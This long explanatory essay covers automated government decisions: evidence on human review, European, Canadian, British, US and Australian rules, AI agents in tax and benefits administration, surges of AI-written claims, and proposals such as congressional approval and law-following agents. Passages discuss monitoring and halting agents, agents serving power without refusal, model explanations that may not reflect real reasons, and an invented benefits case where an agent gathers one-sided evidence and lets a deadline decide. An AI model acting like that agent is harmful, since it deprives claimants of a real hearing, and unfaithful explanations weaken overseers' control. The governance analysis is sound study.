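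Ujué Agudo and colleagues found in a 2024 experiment that wrong advice from an AI system made people less accurate, particularly if they saw it before forming their own judgement. This suggests that an officer should decide before seeing the machine's answer, although automation would then save much less time.

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time the software miscalculated some of the scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

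In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise software. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make a bad system look acceptable and shift blame from the leaders who bought it to the employee who approved its decision. Green proposes that an agency should first have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could use the system.

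Green is right that governments seldom test human sign-off before relying on it, but the Allegheny study shows that it can work. Allegheny's employees had information that the score did not capture, including the call itself. HMRC's experienced staff had payroll records, whereas Michigan's employees could apply the same rules as the software and got many cases wrong. A second person helps most when they have different evidence and enough time to use it. An agency could measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by adding files with known errors to the queue, as airports test their staff by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens.

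### European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes it as a general ban with listed exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents or a law permits it with safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

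Michigan's fully automated fraud findings are the kind of decision Article 22 covers. HMRC could say that its staff made each decision, so the article might not have helped those families. The EU's highest court narrowed this gap in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend.

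The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to giving up a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported that a draft by the member states had then dropped the change. The member states were working on a second draft in April 2026, according to a note from the Council of the EU, where they negotiate. They had not finished in June, when Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticised the Council's version from the opposite side, saying it left too much power to strict regulators.

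The EU's AI Act sets additional duties for "high-risk" systems, including some that decide on welfare benefits. Their makers must control the quality of the data, test accuracy, keep logs and design for human oversight. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Leaseurope, 2026). The delay was partly meant to let organisations see the technical standards first (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). It also covers law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems intended for public authorities that are in use before the rules start have until 2 August 2030 to comply (Eduverse, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*).

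The AI Act's checks on data might have exposed the Dutch risk model's use of nationality. They probably would not have applied to Robodebt, because the act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and Robodebt's income averaging was simple arithmetic. The act also exempts military systems, so it would not apply to Lavender or Maven.

Three national rules address more specific failures. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, which combined data from many Dutch agencies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. A statute authorised the system, but the government would not disclose the risk model and did not automatically tell people that the system had flagged them. The court ruled that the law violated the right to private life because nobody could verify how the system worked. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had accepted a secret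 formula in *Loomis*, on the condition that judges received warnings. The Dutch court's reasoning would also have applied to the secret childcare risk model, but not to the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed full automation of a decision only if a law permits it and the official has no discretion over the result. The agency must also consider relevant facts the person provides that the software would miss. MiDAS would have broken this requirement, because it could record fraud even when a claimant had denied any intent to deceive. Welfare benefits come under a separate, looser provision, which permits automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it.

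France's Constitutional Council ruled in June 2018 that an agency may let an algorithm decide alone if it meets certain conditions. The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm, and officials must be able to explain in detail how the system reached its result. This rules out self-learning systems that change their own rules outside officials' control. When someone appeals to the agency, it cannot rely only on the algorithm again. That last condition addresses the kind of failure seen in Australia's aged care system, where a reviewer could do little except rerun the program.

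### Canada, Britain and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, sorts federal systems into four levels by how much harm they could do and whether it can be undone. The levels range from brief, reversible effects to perpetual, irreversible ones, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. A department answers a questionnaire to determine a system's level and publishes the result. The directive covers simple rule-based software as well as AI, so a scheme like Robodebt would have needed an assessment and tests before its launch. But departments grade their own systems, and the directive is government policy, not a statute.

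Britain kept the EU's Article 22 after it left the union, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, but a stricter rule applies to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. Before the act passed, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* objected that the bill removed existing protections. In a debate on a separate bill about public authorities' algorithms, a minister said that data protection law required "stringent safeguards" for solely automated decisions, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]*.

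The new act treats a decision as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it. HMRC's temporary workers had little to examine except the travel match, so their part might not count as meaningful. In that case, the safeguards could have helped families contest a suspension, but they would not have required HMRC to hear from parents before it stopped paying.

In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Under it, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

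Testing would have caught errors such as ChatGPT labelling a museum's ventilation system as a diversity programme. Yet the memorandum's predecessor, M-24-10, was formally still in force when the first grant letters went out on 1 April. According to Abiri, its rules for AI that affects people's rights included public consultation, notice and human consideration of adverse decisions. Those rules may or may not have covered these grants, but officials who wanted to cancel nearly everything had little use for a more accurate tool. The current memorandum would not have applied to MiDAS, which was a state system, or to the student search, which was an ordinary database match.

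### Australia's unfinished framework

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. Its main mandatory policy covers only AI, and Chaney notes that this excludes most of the government's automated tools, including the aged care program and anything like Robodebt. From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use software for significant decisions, but Carney notes that they may not have to explain how the software works. The government also rejected the Royal Commission's proposal to end automatic secrecy for Cabinet documents, so the public might still not see the plans for a new scheme.

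In July 2026 the Australian Government used its *AI Consumer safety priorities* to promise a framework for regulating automated decisions in federal agencies. The announcement named the attorney-general as responsible but gave no rules or date. The research centre ADM+S pointed out that the Royal Commission had recommended the same thing three years earlier. Carney saw too little detail to justify real optimism, and criticised the government's 2024 consultation paper for neglecting monitoring and enforcement.

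Chaney introduced a bill of her own on 7 September 2026. Its main provisions, summarised in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), would:

- require an agency to assess the risks before automating a significant decision
- generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements
- give people notice and a meaningful explanation
- let a person override high-risk systems, and preserve rights of review
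- create a public register of systems, which the Ombudsman could audit

The bill would apply to simple software as well as AI, so it would have covered Robodebt, and the power to override would fix the main fault in the aged care program. Chaney does not oppose automation, and told Parliament that it could free public servants for cases that need judgement and empathy, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). But the bill relies heavily on the Ombudsman, who had doubts about Robodebt's legality and kept them out of his reports. The bill also lacks government sponsorship. Of the five other bills OPAX lists from Chaney, one is still before Parliament and four dropped off its agenda.

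## AI agents in government decisions

Robodebt's software could compare two totals and raise a debt, but staff still had to take calls, read objections and answer appeals. An AI agent can do much of that work. It pursues a goal over many steps and acts through other software, with little supervision of each step. An agent told to find overpayments could search several databases, write to the recipient, read the reply, ask an employer for records, draft a decision with reasons, stop the payment and respond to an appeal.

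Earlier automated systems made individual decisions cheap, but the procedure around them stayed expensive, so agencies saved money by skipping it. AI agents can make the whole procedure cheap. Agencies then have less excuse for denying people notice or reasons, but a person could also go through every step of due process without any official considering their case.

### Running systems and announced plans

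The United Arab Emirates has one of the most ambitious programmes for using AI agents in government. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that agentic AI would transform half of the government's sectors, services and processes within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* presents the plan as a continuation of 20 years of digital services, including a national digital identity called UAE Pass.

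On 20 May the UAE government launched AI agents for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support (The National, *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits*, 2026). In July the emirate of Ajman renewed a trade licence in a fully automated transaction (The National, *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first*, 2026). A renewal gives the applicant what they asked for, so the applicant needs little procedural protection. A tax audit can end in a demand for money, and it is unclear how much of an audit the agents carry out.

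Most of the rest is still a plan. The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026) describes a programme to assess hundreds of possible uses in 33 government bodies. *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) describes a personal assistant called Mira that will be available from that date. The Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026) reported that the Cabinet had approved Mira as the "unified and exclusive" platform for government services. If "exclusive" means that other channels close, people whom Mira misunderstands may have no other way to get those services.

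The Cabinet approved a wider strategy for agentic AI in the same week. Its targets include training 80,000 federal employees, halving the time government operations take, and improving the quality and accuracy of the results by 90% (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). Only the accuracy target bears on wrongful decisions, and the 90% figure means little without a baseline.

In late 2025, the US Internal Revenue Service began deploying Agentforce, a set of AI agents sold by Salesforce, in several divisions, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Other press reports said these included its appeals office. Estonia's government is upgrading Bürokratt, a simple chatbot, so that it can fetch information from many public databases. Bürokratt is eventually meant to coordinate the agents of different agencies, according to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz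 and colleagues, 2026).

| Government | Use | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Tax audits, procurement, customer service, technical support | Launched in May 2026 |
| Ajman | Renewing a trade licence | One renewal reported in July 2026 |
| Dubai | Hundreds of possible uses in 33 bodies | Assessment announced in October 2026 |
| UAE | Mira, an assistant for government services | Due in March 2027 |
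| UAE | Half of all sectors, services and processes | Target for about April 2028 |
| United States | Agentforce at the tax agency | Deployment began in late 2025 |
| Estonia | Bürokratt as a link between agencies' agents | Upgrade under way, the rest a long-term aim |

There is less public evidence about AI agents in benefits and immigration decisions. A federal website for American cash-assistance agencies recommends the Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* to officials deciding where human review remains essential, which suggests that agencies are at least considering agents. In late 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that US immigration enforcement had paid a company whose AI agents locate people, but there is no sign that these agents decide whether someone may stay in the country.

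### How reliable agents are at office work

According to Rystrøm and colleagues, no evaluation as of June 2026 accurately measured how well agents perform administrative tasks. They also describe agents' abilities as "jagged", because an agent may do a hard task well and fail at one that looks easier. An agency therefore cannot safely assume that an agent with a good general score will handle the agency's files correctly. New York City's chatbot for business owners, built on outside models without enough local testing, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

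The nearest measure of how well AI agents can do government work is GDPval, a test OpenAI published in September 2025. Experienced professionals set tasks from 44 occupations, several of them in government, and other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for a newer model that December, and models have improved a great deal since, so both figures probably understate what agents can do now.

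GDPval tests single pieces of work, whereas an agent handling a benefits case has to get a long series of steps right. If it performed each step correctly 99% of the time and mistakes were independent, it would complete a 20-step case without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). In 100,000 cases, about 18,000 would contain at least one mistake. This is not a forecast, because real agents can notice and correct their own mistakes, and many mistakes do not change the outcome. But it shows why an agency needs to measure results for whole cases.

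### Supervising a process instead of a decision

Rystrøm and colleagues sort public-sector AI into five classes: rules written by people, learned rules that experts can inspect, learned rules that experts cannot inspect, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, and agents. Robodebt's averaging belongs in the first class. An official reviewing a system in the first four classes can mostly ask whether a particular output was right. But an agent's result depends on many earlier choices, such as which database it searched, whom it wrote to and when it stopped looking. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight has to move from checking decisions afterwards to monitoring the agent while it works and intervening when necessary.

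Government departments could limit which databases an agent can change, alert staff when it stops unusually many payments in a day, and give someone the power to halt it. Administrative law is mostly organised around formal decisions, so a claimant can appeal against the letter that ends her benefit, but usually not against an agent's earlier choice not to telephone her employer.

The typology also gives a reason to be cautious about comparing AI agents with earlier scandals. Its review of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government found that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they had studied could support. Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules and could not process a written reply. Their histories show what agencies do when decisions become cheap, but they are weak evidence about the mistakes an AI agent would make.

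### A benefit stopped for undeclared income

An invented case shows where those mistakes could occur. A woman receives 900 a month in income support. In March her former employer pays her 1,400 in holiday pay, which she earned before she claimed. The rules count income in the month a person earns it, so she had nothing to declare. Her welfare agency has told an AI agent to find and stop overpayments.

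| Step | What the agent does | What could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds the 1,400 in tax records | Evidence: the record shows when the employer paid her, not when she earned the money |
| Enquiry | Searches other sources and finds her old advert for dressmaking | Evidence: the agent collects more signs of income and never asks the employer |
| Notice | Posts a message to her online account, with 14 days to reply | Notice: she sees it on day 12, and it does not identify the payment |
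| Reply | Answers her within a minute by asking for a payslip, then for another document | Chance to answer: the deadline passes during the exchange |
| Decision | Drafts three pages of reasons, which an officer approves along with 80 others that day | Reasons: they discuss the evidence at length, but the missed deadline decided the case |
| Action | Stops her benefit and updates a shared database, so a second agent ends her rent rebate | Notice: nobody warned her about the second loss |
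| Appeal | Passes the file to another copy of the same model | Appeal: the reviewer has the same evidence and repeats the mistake |

On paper, she had more due process than people who received Robodebt demands. She got a warning, a quick response to her questions, detailed reasons and an appeal. But nobody with the authority to accept her explanation read it, so the procedure was only a formality. It is also a more convincing formality than a standard letter, because a court that sees three pages of reasons and a complete correspondence may assume that someone weighed the case.

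The agency could have avoided most of this by instructing the agent differently. An agent can ask an employer which period a payment covers at almost no cost, an enquiry that Australian officials stopped making under Robodebt. It could also search for evidence in the claimant's favour, try a letter and a telephone call before treating silence as an answer, and keep the disputed income out of other databases until the appeal is over. A person could hear the appeal, or at least someone could obtain evidence the first agent lacked.

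### What cheap checking does to the agency's accounts

An agency may not make enquiries even when they are cheap. In the earlier example of 100 flagged files, 30 people owed nothing, an officer's check cost 200 and an appeal cost the agency 500. Now suppose an AI agent can check a file or decide an appeal for 10, as accurately as the officer.

| What the agency does | Net gain with officers | Net gain with an agent |
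|---|---|---|
| Checks every file first | 50,000 | 69,000 |
| Sends demands first; 3 of the 30 appeal | 95,300 | 96,770 |
| Sends demands first; all 30 appeal | 54,800 | 69,500 |

The formula based on *Mathews v. Eldridge* already favoured checking when it cost 198 more per file than a demand, and overwhelmingly favours it at 8 more. But if only three people appeal, the agency still gains 27,770 more by sending demands first, and 27,000 of that comes from people who owed nothing. Better technology has not removed the incentive to send demands first, because that incentive never depended only on the cost of checking.

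If all 30 appeal, the advantage shrinks to 500. An agency that uses AI agents therefore has a financial reason to be careful mainly when the people it deals with can easily object. AI is also making it easier for them to object.

### Surges of AI-written claims

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, studied what happens when AI makes it easy for the public to write to the government. They define "flooding" as an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a service. With help from a language model, they considered 2,288 candidate services across 13 areas of government in 12 countries. They counted a case only if AI could plausibly make applying easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. This left 84 possible cases in 11 jurisdictions,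 each checked by a person.

Officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50; both happened in 42. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, attributed most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some submissions exceeded 4,000 pages. Most people seemed to be acting in good faith, but the cases also include fake medical certificates for disability benefits in Brazil and mass challenges to voter registrations in the United States.

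The study cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Officials may blame AI for delays that have other causes, and they may miss its effect on services that use short forms, because they notice AI most easily in long texts. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write text and dealt with the rest of the process themselves. Agents that find a service, complete the forms and submit them without help had not yet visibly contributed to any surge.

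Evidence from American federal courts suggests that the format of a complaint affects whether AI use increases legal citations. *The New Pro Se* (2026) compared complaints filed by people without lawyers before and after AI writing tools became common. Among complaints in people's own format, those that appeared to be AI-written had a median density of legal citations 51% higher than earlier ones. Complaints on the courts' standard forms showed no such increase, and those that appeared to be AI-written had slightly fewer citations for their length. Somebody has to check the extra citations, which do not in themselves make a claim better, since a language model can cite irrelevant or invented cases.

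Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk in services that offer large benefits but are hard to apply for, such as courts and tax returns. The effort of applying used to keep demand down, and AI removes much of that effort. An annual limit, such as one tax return per person, reduces the risk.

The expense of legal procedures limited how many people could challenge a government, as well as how many it could act against. A surge of appeals against Robodebt would have burdened the tribunal, but it would have been useful because most of the complaints would have been justified.

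### Fees and automated replies

Suppose an office has ten officers who each decide five objections a day, and the number arriving rises from 50 a day to 80. The queue grows by 30 every working day. After 20 weeks it holds 3,000 objections, or 12 weeks of work. Hiring six more officers would stop the growth, but that would require a larger budget and months of training. A fee that deters three in eight objectors would stop the growth immediately.

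Governments had responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually on a small scale. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added fees or other obstacles in 14 and made minor changes to the service in 13. Australia considered reintroducing fees for freedom of information requests. Japan blocked some internet addresses from commenting on its energy plan, and a Dutch reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain objections to property valuations.

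Schmitz and colleagues think fees, compulsory visits and similar obstacles will usually protect a government office from being overwhelmed, but they worry about the people a fee or visit keeps out, who tend to be poorer and less comfortable with computers. A fee also screens applicants by their ability to pay rather than the strength of their claims, and charging for a benefits application is illegal in many places. Obstacles may also fail to stop the applicants who cause the most trouble, since a well-funded campaign can pay a fee, and a single very long submission complies with any limit on the number of submissions.

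Automated replies are attractive because they avoid shutting anyone out, and agents could process far more cases than staff do now. But if a claimant's agent writes 40 pages and the agency's agent rejects them within a minute, no person on either side needs to read anything. The hearing disappears because both sides find it cheaper to leave the matter to software. British Columbia's tribunal kept people in charge of its decisions and now has a long backlog, so relying on human judgement at this volume leads to delays.

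With better preparation, governments could sometimes avoid having to choose between fees and automated replies. Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments find out now which services are exposed to a surge in applications, connect those services to digital identity, and clarify which responses are legal. With verified identity, an agency could limit how often each person applies instead of charging everyone a fee. But redesigning a service can take years, so an agency that waits for the surge will probably have only those two options.

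### Whether a government needs people who can refuse

AI agents could also weaken citizens' influence over government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and so must keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI supplies the labour and most of the revenue, elections may continue, but the government has less reason to respond to the public. This can happen without a coup or rebellious AI, through the combined effect of each ministry replacing workers with cheaper software.

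O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that soldiers and civil servants in the US executive branch have strong reasons to resist an abuse of power, because they have their own values, must obey the law, and lack many of the president's legal protections. An AI agent built only to obey would not be deterred by prosecution or disgrace. It could also do more harm than one bad employee, since a single system could do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

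One reply is that officials often complied, as they did with Robodebt and the Dutch repayment demands. Few people were needed even without agents, since two men using a chatbot helped cancel the humanities grants.

The reply weakens the argument but does not defeat it. Staff rarely refused outright in these cases, but they slowed things down, complained and told others what was happening. Warnings from employees helped end Michigan's automated findings, and a whistle-blower told the press about Robodebt. A large staff also gives an inquiry many witnesses to question. Replacing staff with agents would remove the occasional refusal, and it would also remove this source of information unless outsiders could examine what the agents had done.

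### Approval by Congress

O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that Congress replace part of this lost check. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", probably including criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, prosecutions and the use of the military at home. Using an advanced AI system in those areas would be illegal until Congress approved that system. The president would submit a description of the system, its test results, permitted users and safeguards. Congress could then demand changes, limit the scale or set an expiry date before approving the system by ordinary law. Officials who knowingly used an unapproved system could face prosecution.

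O'Keefe's model is the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate concentrates on the people at the top because it cannot interview every clerk. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system does most of a department's work, its design matters at least as much as who runs the department. In one of his examples, an agent combines government records, purchased data and camera footage, finds thousands of unknown crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. A government could direct such a system at its opponents while ignoring similar offences by its friends, and the defendants would find selective prosecution very hard to prove.

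O'Keefe acknowledges that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical expertise, and proposes a new research office to advise it. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* also calls on Congress to improve how it gathers information. The boat strikes continued when Congress failed to agree on them, but under this plan AI would need approval first, so gridlock would keep the system switched off. That would protect people from abuse but also delay useful systems, and a Congress loyal to the president could still approve a dangerous one.

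The plan would have made little difference in most of the cases described so far. It exempts narrow AI, and many agencies would fall outside the protected areas, so Congress would not have had to approve a benefits agent, a database match of students or a chatbot that sorted grants. That may be sensible, because Congress could not examine every such system. But people who lose an income or a grant would still have to rely on the general laws on automated decisions.

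### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe has also argued that governments should use "law-following" AI, meaning agents designed to refuse illegal orders and methods. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes a related proposal to make this design compulsory in some settings. The requirement would give software a version of the duty to refuse illegal orders that soldiers and civil servants already have, but an agent would not risk a career by refusing.

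How a law-following agent acts depends largely on whose reading of the law it follows. Government lawyers first doubted that Robodebt's averaging was lawful, but one later accepted it, so an agent that deferred to the latest advice would have sent the demands. In the Netherlands, a law-following agent would have applied the all-or-nothing rule because the highest administrative court upheld it for years. The US government also has a legal opinion that justifies the boat strikes.

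An agent could instead form its own legal judgement, but then a company's training choices would determine when the government may act. As a middle course, the agent could stop when the law is seriously disputed and refer the question to a court or an independent lawyer. Such a referral would have been valuable under Robodebt, where officials avoided a ruling for years.

O'Keefe concedes that law-following AI cannot prevent everything, because the law has gaps and a capable agent will be good at finding them. The workshop's participants discussed the opposite danger, "perfect enforcement", in which AI applies every rule to everyone. Officials have always overlooked small breaches, sometimes unfairly but often out of mercy, and such a system would not allow that.

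### Reasons, records and the power to stop

Legislatures have long delegated work to agencies that know more than they do and may have different aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests applying to AI the rules that American law developed for that problem. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" and must explicitly authorize it to decide matters of major importance. The agency must consider the evidence, consult the public on new rules and give its true reasons, not a justification it invents later. Judges can check whether these rules were followed even when they do not understand the technical subject.

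Caputo writes about using AI to help govern AI and calls the analysis preliminary, but the rules fit a benefits agent fairly well. "Stop overpayments" is a poor instruction because it omits the duty to pay people what they are owed. The requirement to give true reasons is harder to meet, because a language model's explanation may not reflect the basis of its decision. Caputo hopes that research into how AI models work will eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Until then, the agency needs evidence besides the explanation, such as a record of what the agent did.

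*Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) sets out four principles for state and local agencies: a clear purpose, human oversight, the reduction of known risks and an accessible audit trail. In the invented case, the trail would show that the agent searched for adverts and never contacted the employer. A claimant who could read it would have a specific ground for appeal. The playbook says that small teams may not meet every goal and should record what they have left out and why. This is realistic for an early trial, but it gives little assurance to someone whose benefit has stopped.

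An audit trail can also be too long to use. If an agent handles 100,000 cases in 200 steps each, the log has 20 million entries. An agency could instead have officers reinvestigate a random sample of 400 closed cases from the beginning, without seeing the agent's conclusions. This would estimate the share of wrong decisions to within about five percentage points. If each investigation cost 200, the total would be 80,000, or less than 1 for each case the agent handled. The sample would also include people who never appealed.

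Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the guidance advises agencies to evaluate agents continuously, keep people accountable and be able to roll a system back. Restoring an earlier version of the software is useful, but it does not withdraw letters the agent has already sent or return money people needed for rent. Agencies would also need a way to find everyone affected by a fault and restore their payments, including in other agencies' databases.

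International advice is at an earlier stage. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) warns that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements to govern them. The working group's members, who come from governments with different legal traditions, began by asking what good practice should look like. For AI more widely, the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) advises combining the foundations for using it, such as data and skills, with guardrails and the involvement of the people affected.

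Few governments had followed that advice completely. Of 36 OECD countries, 35 used AI in at least one area of government, but only 14 required a risk assessment before deployment, 11 audited systems afterwards, and eight had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain. Most of the data predate the recent spread of agents, and Germany and the United States did not take part. The OECD found that governments mostly used generative AI for lower-risk work such as drafting and summaries. A missing complaints channel matters less for that work than it would for an agent that can stop a payment.
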